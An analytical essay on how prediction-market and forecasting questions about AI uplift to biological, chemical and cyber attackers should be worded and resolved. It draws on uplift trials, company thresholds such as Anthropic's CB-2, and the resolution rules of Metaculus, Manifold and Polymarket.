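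The same trial shows why a question should specify the statistical test and which participants the analysis includes. AI's effect on growing cells was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), but not among everyone assigned to the two arms (p = 0.059). Both tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for a benefit. A two-sided test would roughly double both p-values, putting even the first at the usual 5% threshold.

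Manifold is a prediction market where users write questions and trade mostly play money on the answers. Its question *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses OpenAI's definitions as they stood on December 19, 2023, so later changes to them can't affect it. But it resolves when its author is at least 90% confident that a model has met a definition, so forecasters also have to predict what will convince the author.

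In a comment on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, the question's creator said that a lab's claim of "extensive capacity to aid" would be too vague for a YES, but an announcement that rigorous experiments had shown expert-level knowledge would probably be enough. This rule belongs in the criteria, where every forecaster would see it. It also accepts knowledge in place of a complete plan, and neither standard specifies which attacker could use what the AI provides.

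### A question about "non-expert humans"

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions, because people tend to make claims about AI that are too vague to refute. One became Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*. In June 2025, traders put the chance that such a system would exist at 57% by the start of 2026 and 87% by the start of 2030.

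The question's title is about CBRN weapons, but its full text covers "sophisticated cyber attacks", biological or nuclear weapons, and anything else that causes severe harm, so a finding about cyber attacks alone could settle it. Someone might cite *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), a case study suggesting that AI agents make it easier for novices to start entering hacking competitions. Starting to compete is very different from carrying out a sophisticated attack, but the question doesn't specify how closely a proxy must resemble a real attack.

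The AI system only has to exist, so an unreleased model counts. The question could resolve YES based on the radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues found, even though the developers changed the model before release. Carlini's definition of an AI system excludes anything that receives human input. This exclusion makes sense for questions about what AI can do alone, but an uplift question needs a person to use the system.

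"Non-expert humans" sets no minimum or maximum level of expertise. Anthropic has used "non-expert" for teams that each included a biologist with a PhD. Since the question relies mainly on companies' reports, a result for those teams might count.

The criteria exclude a model that acts like "a somewhat better search engine", which at least suggests a baseline. But the model must also make people "significantly better", and the criteria don't define that with a number. If someone believes the companies are untrustworthy, the resolver can use independent reports instead. The question doesn't specify who has to believe this, or what to do when two companies disagree.

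A rewrite should split the question by type of attack. The biological part could read:

> Will a randomised trial published between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 find that AI raised novices' success rate at a harmless laboratory task by at least 10 percentage points over internet search without AI?
>
> Novices are adults who work alone, have no degree in a life science and have at most two weeks' laboratory experience. A trial counts only if at least 80% of its participants fit this description. The researchers supply the laboratory and allow 150 to 600 hours of work within six months. Between 5% and 60% of the search group must complete the task. The result is the difference between the two groups on the main measure, counting everyone assigned to them, and its two-sided 95% confidence interval must exclude zero. Any AI system counts, released or not, with or without safeguards.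 The question resolves NO if eligible trials appear and none meets these conditions, and is void if no eligible trial appears.

The 80% rule would allow a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models, since 81% of the original trial's participants were undergraduates. The limits on the search group's success rate exclude tasks that are nearly impossible and tasks that leave AI little room to help.

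### A question about high-school educated people

Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* names high-school-educated people in its title and covers the period to the end of 2029. It resolves YES on any of five kinds of evidence. Its price was 70% in September 2025.

| Evidence | Whose uplift | What it would establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named safety body states that AI has materially lowered barriers | "Non-expert individuals" | The body's opinion |
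| A government-backed, peer-reviewed study or an official attack exercise | "High-school educated individuals" | A gain of unspecified size |
| A peer-reviewed study of at least two models at a prestigious venue, or a replicated study elsewhere | "Non-experts" | A gain of unspecified size |
| Officials document a plot that AI materially enabled | Someone with no post-secondary STEM education | One case |
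| A new regulation or export control cites the risk | "Non-expert actors" | Lawmakers' concern |

Only the second row matches the title, but its population is unclear. An undergraduate's highest completed qualification is usually a high-school diploma, so most of Active Site's participants were arguably "high-school educated". The fourth row includes a professor of history but excludes someone who took one college chemistry course. The last row doesn't require AI to have helped anyone, because lawmakers can act before a risk materialises.

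The third row may already be enough for a YES. The website of ICLR, one of the conferences the question names, lists the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used several models and found a large gain. A strict resolver could object that the website also covers workshops, or that answering biology questions isn't "threat creation". But nothing in that row excludes the study because of its participants, most of whom had STEM backgrounds, so a question about high-school educated people could resolve YES based on the results of people with far more education.

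The next table shows how the two original questions would treat the main studies.

| Study | "Non-expert humans" | "High-school educated" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | Only if the resolver distrusts companies' reports | No, because it found no clear gain |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only if the resolver distrusts companies' reports | Possibly YES |
| Gupta and colleagues | Counts, and could settle it | Probably not, because it tested one company's model |
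| Anthropic's 2025 planning trial | Counts | Only if a named body relies on it |
| Los Alamos pilot | Only if the resolver distrusts companies' reports | No, because it was a tiny trial of laboratory staff |
| Schachner | Only if the resolver distrusts companies' reports | No, because it concerns cyber skills |

Having five routes also raises the price. If the routes were independent and each had a 21% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 70%, the same as the market price. At that price, traders could still think that uplift to high-school educated people will probably never be demonstrated.

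The rewrite keeps the population in the title and drops the other four:

> Will a randomised trial published between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 find that AI raised the success rate of high-school educated people at a harmless laboratory task by at least 10 percentage points over internet search without AI?
>
> High-school educated people are adults who have finished secondary school, have never enrolled in post-secondary education and have at most two weeks' laboratory experience. At least 80% of participants must fit this description. All other terms are the same as in the novice question.

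Official statements, plots and regulations can each have their own question. None of the existing trials was designed around people without a STEM degree, and researchers would need to choose the task carefully. Righetti estimates that this group would gain less than one point. Detecting a gain that small would take more than 1,000 people in each arm, and it would be too small to meet a ten-point threshold. An easier task, such as growing cells, would be more informative.

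### Righetti's threshold

Righetti's threshold for an AI laboratory coach is a better template than either original Manifold question. A model crosses it if a randomised trial finds that AI enables 10 percentage points more STEM bachelor's graduates to complete a defined laboratory task, from start to finish, within three months. The threshold specifies the participants' education, the study design, the proxy, the time limit and the size of the effect. Righetti offers it as an example for building risk scenarios and expects assessors to use several kinds of test in practice. It still leaves several details unspecified for use as resolution criteria.

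The report's table gives the increase as "10 percentage points", but a footnote in its summary refers to "an additional 10%" of graduates. From a baseline of 1%, an increase of ten percentage points gives 11%, whereas a relative increase of 10% gives 1.1%. Righetti clearly means percentage points, but a question that copied the footnote would leave room for dispute.

The threshold doesn't specify a baseline either, although elsewhere Righetti compares AI with existing tools such as the internet. It also has no skill ceiling, so it could cover someone with a biology PhD, who usually has a bachelor's degree too, as well as a computing graduate who has never entered a laboratory. "Three months" could mean 500 hours of full-time work or a few evenings a week.

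It is also unclear what a trial must "find" for the question to resolve YES. If AI raised success from 1% to 11%, about 90 people in each arm would be enough to distinguish the gain from zero. But if the true gain is exactly ten points, a trial will report less than that about half the time by chance. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above ten points would prevent lucky YES results, but a trial with 90 people per arm would then have to observe a gain of more than 18 points. For most questions, it makes sense to require an estimate of at least ten points and an interval that excludes zero. The writer should warn forecasters that if the true gain is near the threshold, the question could resolve YES or NO by chance.

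Finally, the threshold has no rule for harmless substitutes, which researchers may need for safety, or for what happens if nobody runs the trial. The Active Site trial comes close but doesn't qualify, because it lasted eight weeks, most participants hadn't graduated, and the tasks were separate.

### Four parallel questions

The questions below cover the four attackers. All of them concern biology, use harmless tasks and accept results published from January 2027 to December 2029. The baseline is internet search without AI, and the researchers must record which AI systems were used and whether safeguards were on. A question is void if no eligible study appears.

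1. Novices: Will a randomised trial find that AI adds at least 10 percentage points to the share of novices who complete a laboratory task? The definitions are those in the rewritten novice question.
2. Graduate students: Will AI close at least half of the gap between students and specialists on a graded research task lasting one working week? The students are in their second to fifth year of a life-science PhD and have never worked in the specialists' field. The specialists have a doctorate and five years' experience in that field.
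3. Organised groups: In an exercise with at least ten teams in each arm, will teams with AI score at least 10 points higher out of 100 than teams without it? Each team has five to ten people, including one to three with relevant PhDs, and works for four weeks within a fixed budget.
4. States: Will a panel of at least 12 people who have managed large government biology projects estimate that AI shortens a specified three-year defensive project by at least a quarter? The answer is the panel's median.

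Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, and the student question tests this. It needs three groups: students without AI, students with AI, and specialists without AI. If their average scores are 40, 55 and 70 respectively, AI has closed half of the gap between the unaided students and the specialists. The specialists should lead the unaided students by at least 20 points, because with a gap of four points, a chance difference of two points between the student groups would count as closing half of it.

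The question has to define "specialist" explicitly. There is no consensus on who counts as an expert, according to *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks. Its experts are biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience. *ABC-Bench* also acknowledges that experts would normally use dedicated design tools for some of the tasks it sets as programming problems. If specialists in the student trial can't use their normal tools, the students may seem to have caught up only because the specialists were held back.

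For groups, Righetti's threshold for AI help with planning uses a panel of judges and a pass mark of 7 out of 9. Some teams might reach that mark without AI, so the question measures uplift by comparing teams that have AI with teams that don't. The graders must not know which teams had AI. Before grading, Gupta and colleagues removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from plans, and they brought in another expert when two graders differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. A group exercise could use both methods.

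A ten-point difference between two groups of ten teams is weak evidence. If team scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and AI makes no difference, the question will still resolve YES about 7% of the time. Reliably detecting a true ten-point gain would take about 70 teams, half in each arm, and RAND's study had only fifteen. The question uses the smaller exercise because the larger one will probably never happen.

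A cyberattack version of the group question could follow the live 24-hour competition described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). The researchers logged how people worked with AI and also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. Comparing the teams' scores with the agents' would show whether the teams added anything to what the AI could do alone, but measuring uplift would also require teams without AI.

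The state question depends on expert judgement, but it is the most likely of the four to resolve because the writer can organise the panel in advance. *AI and Biological Risk* asks whether "significant support" for experts might mean doubling the speed of development or halving its budget, either of which would give a measurable question. The state question's threshold is lower, at nine months saved out of three years, but it applies to the whole project and not just to design. If the organisers weight the panel's estimates by Cooke's method, they can draw the test questions from past projects whose duration is on record.

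### Checking the forecasts against one another

The four probabilities don't have to rise or fall with skill, because uplift doesn't. A forecaster could reasonably give the student question 70% and the state question 10%, since a state already has specialists. Success rates are more constrained, because students with AI should do at least as well as novices with AI on the same task, given the same equipment and time. Asking for each attacker's success rate with and without AI makes it easy to check this and to spot impossible gains, such as ten percentage points on top of 95%.

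The group and student forecasts should also be consistent. If AI can replace a specialist for a student, it should help a team that lacks one. A forecaster who gives the student question 80% and the group question 10% needs a reason for the difference, such as a belief that teams already have the expertise they need.

The answers aren't independent either, because the same advance in AI could affect all four. If each question has a 40% chance of resolving YES, multiplying the four probabilities gives a 2.6% chance that all four do. The true chance could be much higher, up to 40%.

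The high-school and novice questions allow a stricter check. Any trial that resolves the high-school question YES also resolves the novice question YES, so the novice question must be at least as likely to resolve YES. This rule doesn't apply to forecasts that assume an eligible trial appears. Suppose a high-school trial has a 10% chance of appearing and a 50% chance of a positive result if it does, while the figures for a novice trial are 60% and 20%. The overall chances of YES are then 5% and 12%, which satisfies the rule even though 50% is larger than 20%. Each question should therefore have a companion question on whether an eligible study will appear.

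Forecasts of uplift should also be consistent with forecasts of harm. A question writer can link the two, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its surveys of outbreak risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.3% overall and at 0.7% if the novice question resolves YES. If the forecaster gives YES a 20% chance, the implied risk without a YES is 0.2%. If they give it a 40% chance, the implied risk falls to about 0.03%. Few people would believe that the lack of a positive trial makes an outbreak that unlikely, so at least one of the forecasts needs to change.

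### Narrow or broad

A narrow question has a clear meaning, but researchers may never study the population it specifies. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI helps that population but sees only a 15% chance of a study. If the question resolves NO when no study appears, the forecast can't go above 15%, and readers may take that as doubt about AI. If the question is voided instead, there is an 85% chance that nobody learns anything or gets a score, which gives forecasters little reason to work on it.

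Relying on a single source causes a similar problem. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) depends on one company's report about one threshold. About two months after it opened, it had one forecaster, whose estimate was later than June 2036. The forecaster may have expected Google's models to stay below the threshold, or expected Google never to report crossing it.

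More studies can count as evidence for a question about a broad population, but the answer may not be useful. A company considering identity checks for novices would learn little from a YES about "non-experts" if the study's participants were scientists working outside their field. A broad population makes sense when the decision is also broad, such as whether to fund any research on AI uplift.

In most other cases, the narrow question is better, provided the writer widens it slightly to match the people researchers recruit. Righetti's threshold would be much more likely to resolve if it also accepted final-year STEM students, who differ little from new graduates. Accepting everyone without a biology PhD would also help it resolve, but by Righetti's estimates, some people in that group are ten times as likely as others to succeed without AI.

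## Settling a question when the evidence concerns a different attacker

A question about trained biologists may reach its deadline when the only new trial recruited undergraduates. One forecaster will argue that the trial settles the question, and another that it's irrelevant. Either could be right, depending on the wording and on how the two populations overlap. A resolver can work through it in five steps:

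1. Fix the attacker from the resolution criteria as they stood when the question opened.
2. Find out who the evidence is about.
3. Test whether one population contains the other.
4. Apply the question's rule for evidence about other people, if it has one.
5. Choose YES, NO, waiting or annulment, and publish the reasons.

In the second step, the people who enrolled matter more than what the researchers call them. Anthropic's "non-experts", for example, included chemists with doctorates.

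The third step depends on whether the question asks about *any* member of a group or the average member. Suppose the question is about people without a biology degree, and a trial finds that AI helps computing students who don't have one. If the question asks whether AI helps any such people, the answer is YES. If it asks about the average person without a biology degree, the trial isn't enough, because computing students may be unusually good at using AI. A null result wouldn't settle either version. Suppose instead that the question is about computing students and the trial recruited a range of people without biology degrees. A positive average effect shows that some participants benefited, but the computing students may not have. The resolver needs the trial's separate estimate for computing students, which will often be too imprecise to use.

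If the question has no fallback rule, the resolver shouldn't invent one after seeing the result, since the choice of rule could decide the answer. A colleague can describe the study's participants and methods without revealing its findings, so that the resolver decides whether the study is eligible before reading the result.

A lack of evidence before the deadline is a reason to wait. At the deadline, its effect depends on the question's wording. "Will a trial published by 2028 find that AI helps PhD biologists?" resolves NO if no trial has found this, even if AI helps them enormously. A lack of evidence doesn't settle "Will AI help PhD biologists by 2028?", because AI may have helped them without anyone measuring it. Unless the criteria cover this case, the resolver should annul the question (cancel it without scoring anyone).

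The published reasons can be short:

The question is about people with doctorates in biology. The trial enrolled none, and the criteria have no rule for evidence about other people. The question stays open until December 31, 2027, and will be annulled if no eligible study has appeared by then.

### What the platforms allow

As of October 2025, Metaculus had two ways to cancel a question. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or when the question relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. A study that never states who took part therefore points to Ambiguous, while a well-described study of novices, offered for a question that never defined its attacker, points to annulment. (Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, so older questions may use Ambiguous for both.)

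Metaculus follows the written criteria whenever it can, and they override any conflicting text in the background section. If the background describes lone terrorists but the criteria say "any user", a result for any user counts. Staff may clarify an open question, mostly when it is new, when its criteria conflict, or when they can add detail without substantially changing the meaning. They might be able to define "novice" in the first week, but probably not after a trial has come out. Metaculus also requires stronger evidence for complaints about a closed question if nobody raised the problem while it was open, so a forecaster who notices an undefined attacker should comment straight away.

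Metaculus also warns about questions that can realistically resolve only as YES or Annulled. An uplift question has this problem if the resolver accepts a positive result from a study of almost anyone but a null result only from a study of the exact attacker the question specifies. Forecasters who notice this should predict nearly 100%, whatever they think about uplift, because they will be scored only if the question resolves YES. A resolver should therefore apply the same eligibility test to positive and null results.

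For its most important questions, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council of one or more people who decide the resolution. This would suit uplift questions, where someone has to read a trial's methods. In competitions, Metaculus decides every resolution at its sole discretion, and if it later corrects a mistake, it generally leaves the prizes unchanged.

Manifold leaves much more to the person who wrote the question. According to its *FAQ* as of April 2026, creators resolve their own questions and may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn their decisions only in exceptional circumstances. Under an undated guide for Manifold moderators, which may no longer be in force, moderators should leave a resolution alone if it is defensible, "even if poorly". So a creator who believes that results from novices are good enough evidence about experts could probably use a trial of novices to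 resolve a question about experts. If the criteria are unclear and the creator has disappeared, moderators following the guide cancel the question unless three out of three agree on how to read it.

The four parallel questions proposed above are void if no eligible study appears. On Manifold, only moderators and staff can cancel a question, and creators aren't supposed to count on them to do so. Each question would therefore have to resolve NO in that case, with a companion question on whether a study will appear.

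Creators on Manifold can also resolve a question to a percentage, although the platform generally recommends a full YES or NO. A creator who has evidence only about novices might resolve a question about experts to 30% because they think there is a 30% chance that AI helps experts, but this rewards traders for guessing the creator's opinion.

### Does the Active Site result mean that AI gives no uplift?

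The eight-week trial of novices found no significant effect of AI on completing the core laboratory tasks. Nobody prominent appears to have claimed outright that this proves AI gives no uplift, but an earlier null result was read in much that way. *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search* called OpenAI's 2024 study an "antidote" to anxiety about AI, although that study could reliably detect only a large effect. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against repeating the mistake by confusing "not much novice uplift" with "not much risk".

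The best argument for a broad reading is that the result surprised people who had thought hard about the subject. In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one of the trial's senior authors writes that the result suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from AI's scores on biology tests. Some forecasters also lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, though only 40% did so, and Parry and colleagues describe them as a majority in their summary.

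Waiting for better evidence on novices may not change the answer soon, either. After learning the result, the median forecaster expected 7% of AI users to finish the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Compared with the original trial's internet group, even the 2030 figure would be a gain of less than five points. (Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so these forecasts could be too low as well.)

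The argument against a broad reading is that trained people should benefit from a better model sooner than novices. Hong and colleagues think difficulty questioning the models may explain why their novices gained less than the trained researchers who have worked successfully with AI "co-scientists". The forum post concludes that uplift to novices is a late warning sign, because experts may have been using the same capabilities for years by the time it shows up in a trial.

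A commenter on the post replies that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wants to kill millions of people, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. The post's author answers that experts with harmful intent exist, and that measuring expert uplift would still give an earlier warning. Righetti's estimates lend some support to both arguments, since PhDs account for most of the risk without AI and STEM graduates for most of it with AI.

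The trial enrolled nobody with a doctorate, so it can't settle a question about PhD biologists in either direction. For a question about novices using mid-2025 AI, it supports resolving NO only if the question asks about a large gain, such as the ten points discussed earlier. Neither judgment requires the resolver to decide which group is more dangerous. The question "Does AI give uplift?" specifies neither an attacker nor the size of the gain, so the resolver's best choice is to clarify it early or annul it.

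The forum post proposes a design for experts, who vary so much that two small groups may not be comparable. Each expert would do one task with the internet alone and a similar task with AI, and half would start with AI. Researchers would then compare each expert's two results. They would also have to vary which task people did with AI, or a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of AI. Another commenter thinks ordinary random assignment would probably be enough with about 100 experts.

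### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Two forecasters might have disagreed about whether AI would "significantly help sophisticated attackers" by the middle of 2026. The one who said YES can quote that sentence, which comes from Anthropic, the company with the best access to the evidence and little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. The one who said NO can reply that Anthropic found the model didn't meet its threshold for sophisticated attackers.

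The statements are compatible, because CB-2 now concerns whether AI can replace a scarce specialist. A model that couldn't do that could still save months for a team that already has a specialist. Under the forecasters' wording, the YES side has the better argument, because a model can "significantly help" without replacing anyone, but other wordings would give different answers.

| Question | Answer from the June 2026 statements | Reason |
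| --- | --- | --- |
| Will Anthropic report that Mythos 5 has crossed CB-2? | NO | Anthropic judged that it hadn't |
| Will Anthropic state that a model can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers? | YES | It used almost these words |
| Will Anthropic state this about a model with its safeguards on? | Wait | The sentence is about the model without them |
| Will Anthropic state that a model significantly uplifts state programmes? | Wait | States may be well resourced, but the sentence doesn't name them |
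| Will a controlled trial find significant uplift to expert teams? | Wait | A company's overall judgement isn't a trial result |
| Will Anthropic state that a model helps novices create novel weapons? | Wait | The sentence is about a much stronger attacker |

Each "wait" becomes a NO if the deadline passes without the statement or trial.

Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. Independent reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that a crossing was unlikely, but criticised Anthropic for relying heavily on subjective ratings from a few experts. They also estimated that human participants in one automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic had let outside organisations assess a near-final version for some other risks, but disclosed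 no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply.

The reviewers' agreement is only weak confirmation, because they worked from evidence that Anthropic had chosen to publish and could check its reasoning but not its unpublished data. A question that requires "independent confirmation" should therefore specify what the reviewers must have access to. The reviewers' criticisms don't change the answer to a question that resolves on Anthropic's verdict. If the question is whether the model can replace a specialist, the criticisms are a reason to be less sure of NO, but they don't establish YES.

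### When a company rewords its threshold

Anthropic's upper threshold, the subject of the April 2025 question, changed from covering uplift to moderately resourced state programmes to covering the replacement of a specialist. The resolver could use the old text, the new text or the evident intent.

The argument for using the old text is that it is fair to forecasters, who read it before making their forecasts. It also prevents a company from changing the answer by editing its policy. But once Anthropic stops reporting against the old text, the resolver has to judge whether the model meets it, usually with less evidence than Anthropic has. Mythos 5 would be hard to resolve. Anthropic's sentence about well-resourced threat actors seems to support YES, but the old threshold was about *moderately* resourced *states*, which might not be able to make the same use of the model.

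Resolving by the new text keeps the decision with the people who have seen the unpublished results. It is the natural choice if the question was about what Anthropic would report, since forecasters should expect companies to revise their policies. Metaculus similarly distinguishes questions that track an organisation's statements from questions that use the organisation only as a good guide to the truth. When a source becomes obsolete, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent unless the question rules that out, but a threshold about a different attacker isn't equivalent.

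Some resolvers would ask what the writer was trying to find out. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, disputes on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, are settled mainly by the written criteria, but the market's spirit and intent, especially at its creation, also count. Considering intent can prevent absurd results. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a question about student debt on Kalshi, another real-money market, where many traders lost money because the detailed criteria didn't match the headline question. However, people disagree about intent. One reader will think the April 2025 question was about states, and another that it was about the most dangerous level of AI, whoever uses it. Polymarket's *How are markets clarified?* states that the rules decide how a market resolves, while the title only describes the market.

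A sensible approach is to apply both the old and the new text. If both lead to the same answer, that answer stands. If they don't, a question about what the company will report should follow the new text. A question about what AI can do should follow the old text if the public evidence is clear enough to apply it, and the resolver should annul the question if it isn't. The writer's intent is most useful for deciding which kind of question was asked.

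Metaculus' rules support annulment in that last case, because their examples of assumptions that can fail include the assumption that a source's methods will stay the same. Under those rules, the "High" question discussed earlier would have fit annulment better than AMBIGUOUS, because everyone knew what OpenAI had done.

A rewording is much easier to deal with on the day it happens than at the deadline. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify their criteria if events make the original ones unworkable, and Polymarket can add "Additional context" to a market's rules. The fairest clarification is usually that the text from the opening date still applies, because adopting the new text would change the question for everyone who has already made a forecast.

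### What each mismatch permits

Evidence about experts can still limit how much AI could help novices, because experts with AI should do at least as well as novices with AI. The uplift to novices, in percentage points, can't be larger than their success rate with AI. So if experts with AI succeed only 8% of the time, AI can't add more than eight points for novices, and a question with a ten-point threshold resolves NO. The sample has to be large enough, though. None of the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. Bringing that upper limit below 10% would take 29 failures in 29 attempts.

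Results for novices can show that AI helps experts if someone has also tested experts without AI. Suppose novices with AI complete a task 60% of the time and experts without AI complete it 40% of the time. Experts with AI should then reach at least 60%, a gain of 20 points or more. This inference holds only if both groups had the same task, time and equipment, and if training doesn't make people worse at using AI.

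The average result of a trial with a mixed sample may not show who benefited from AI. Suppose 80% of the participants are students and 20% have PhDs, and AI raises the overall success rate by six percentage points. If the PhDs succeed 70% of the time without AI, they could gain up to 30 points, which would account for the whole increase even if the students gained nothing. The average would be the same if the PhDs gained nothing and the students gained 7.5 points.

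The table applies to questions that have no fallback rule and are about AI's effect, not about whether someone will publish a result.

| Mismatch | What a positive result permits | What a null result permits | Resolution if nothing better appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence on novices, question on experts | A minimum for experts' success with AI, and for their uplift only if unaided experts did the same task | No conclusion about experts | Wait, then annul |
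| Evidence on experts, question on novices | No conclusion about whether novices could use the same help | NO if experts with AI almost always failed, otherwise no conclusion | Wait, then annul, unless the experts' failures justify NO |
| Mixed sample, question on one group | Somebody gained, and the group did if its separate result shows it | No large average gain, though one group may have gained | Use the group's separate result if it is precise enough, otherwise wait, then annul |
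| Unstated population | Somebody gained | No conclusion about the attacker in the question | Ask the researchers, and resolve as Ambiguous if nobody can find out |
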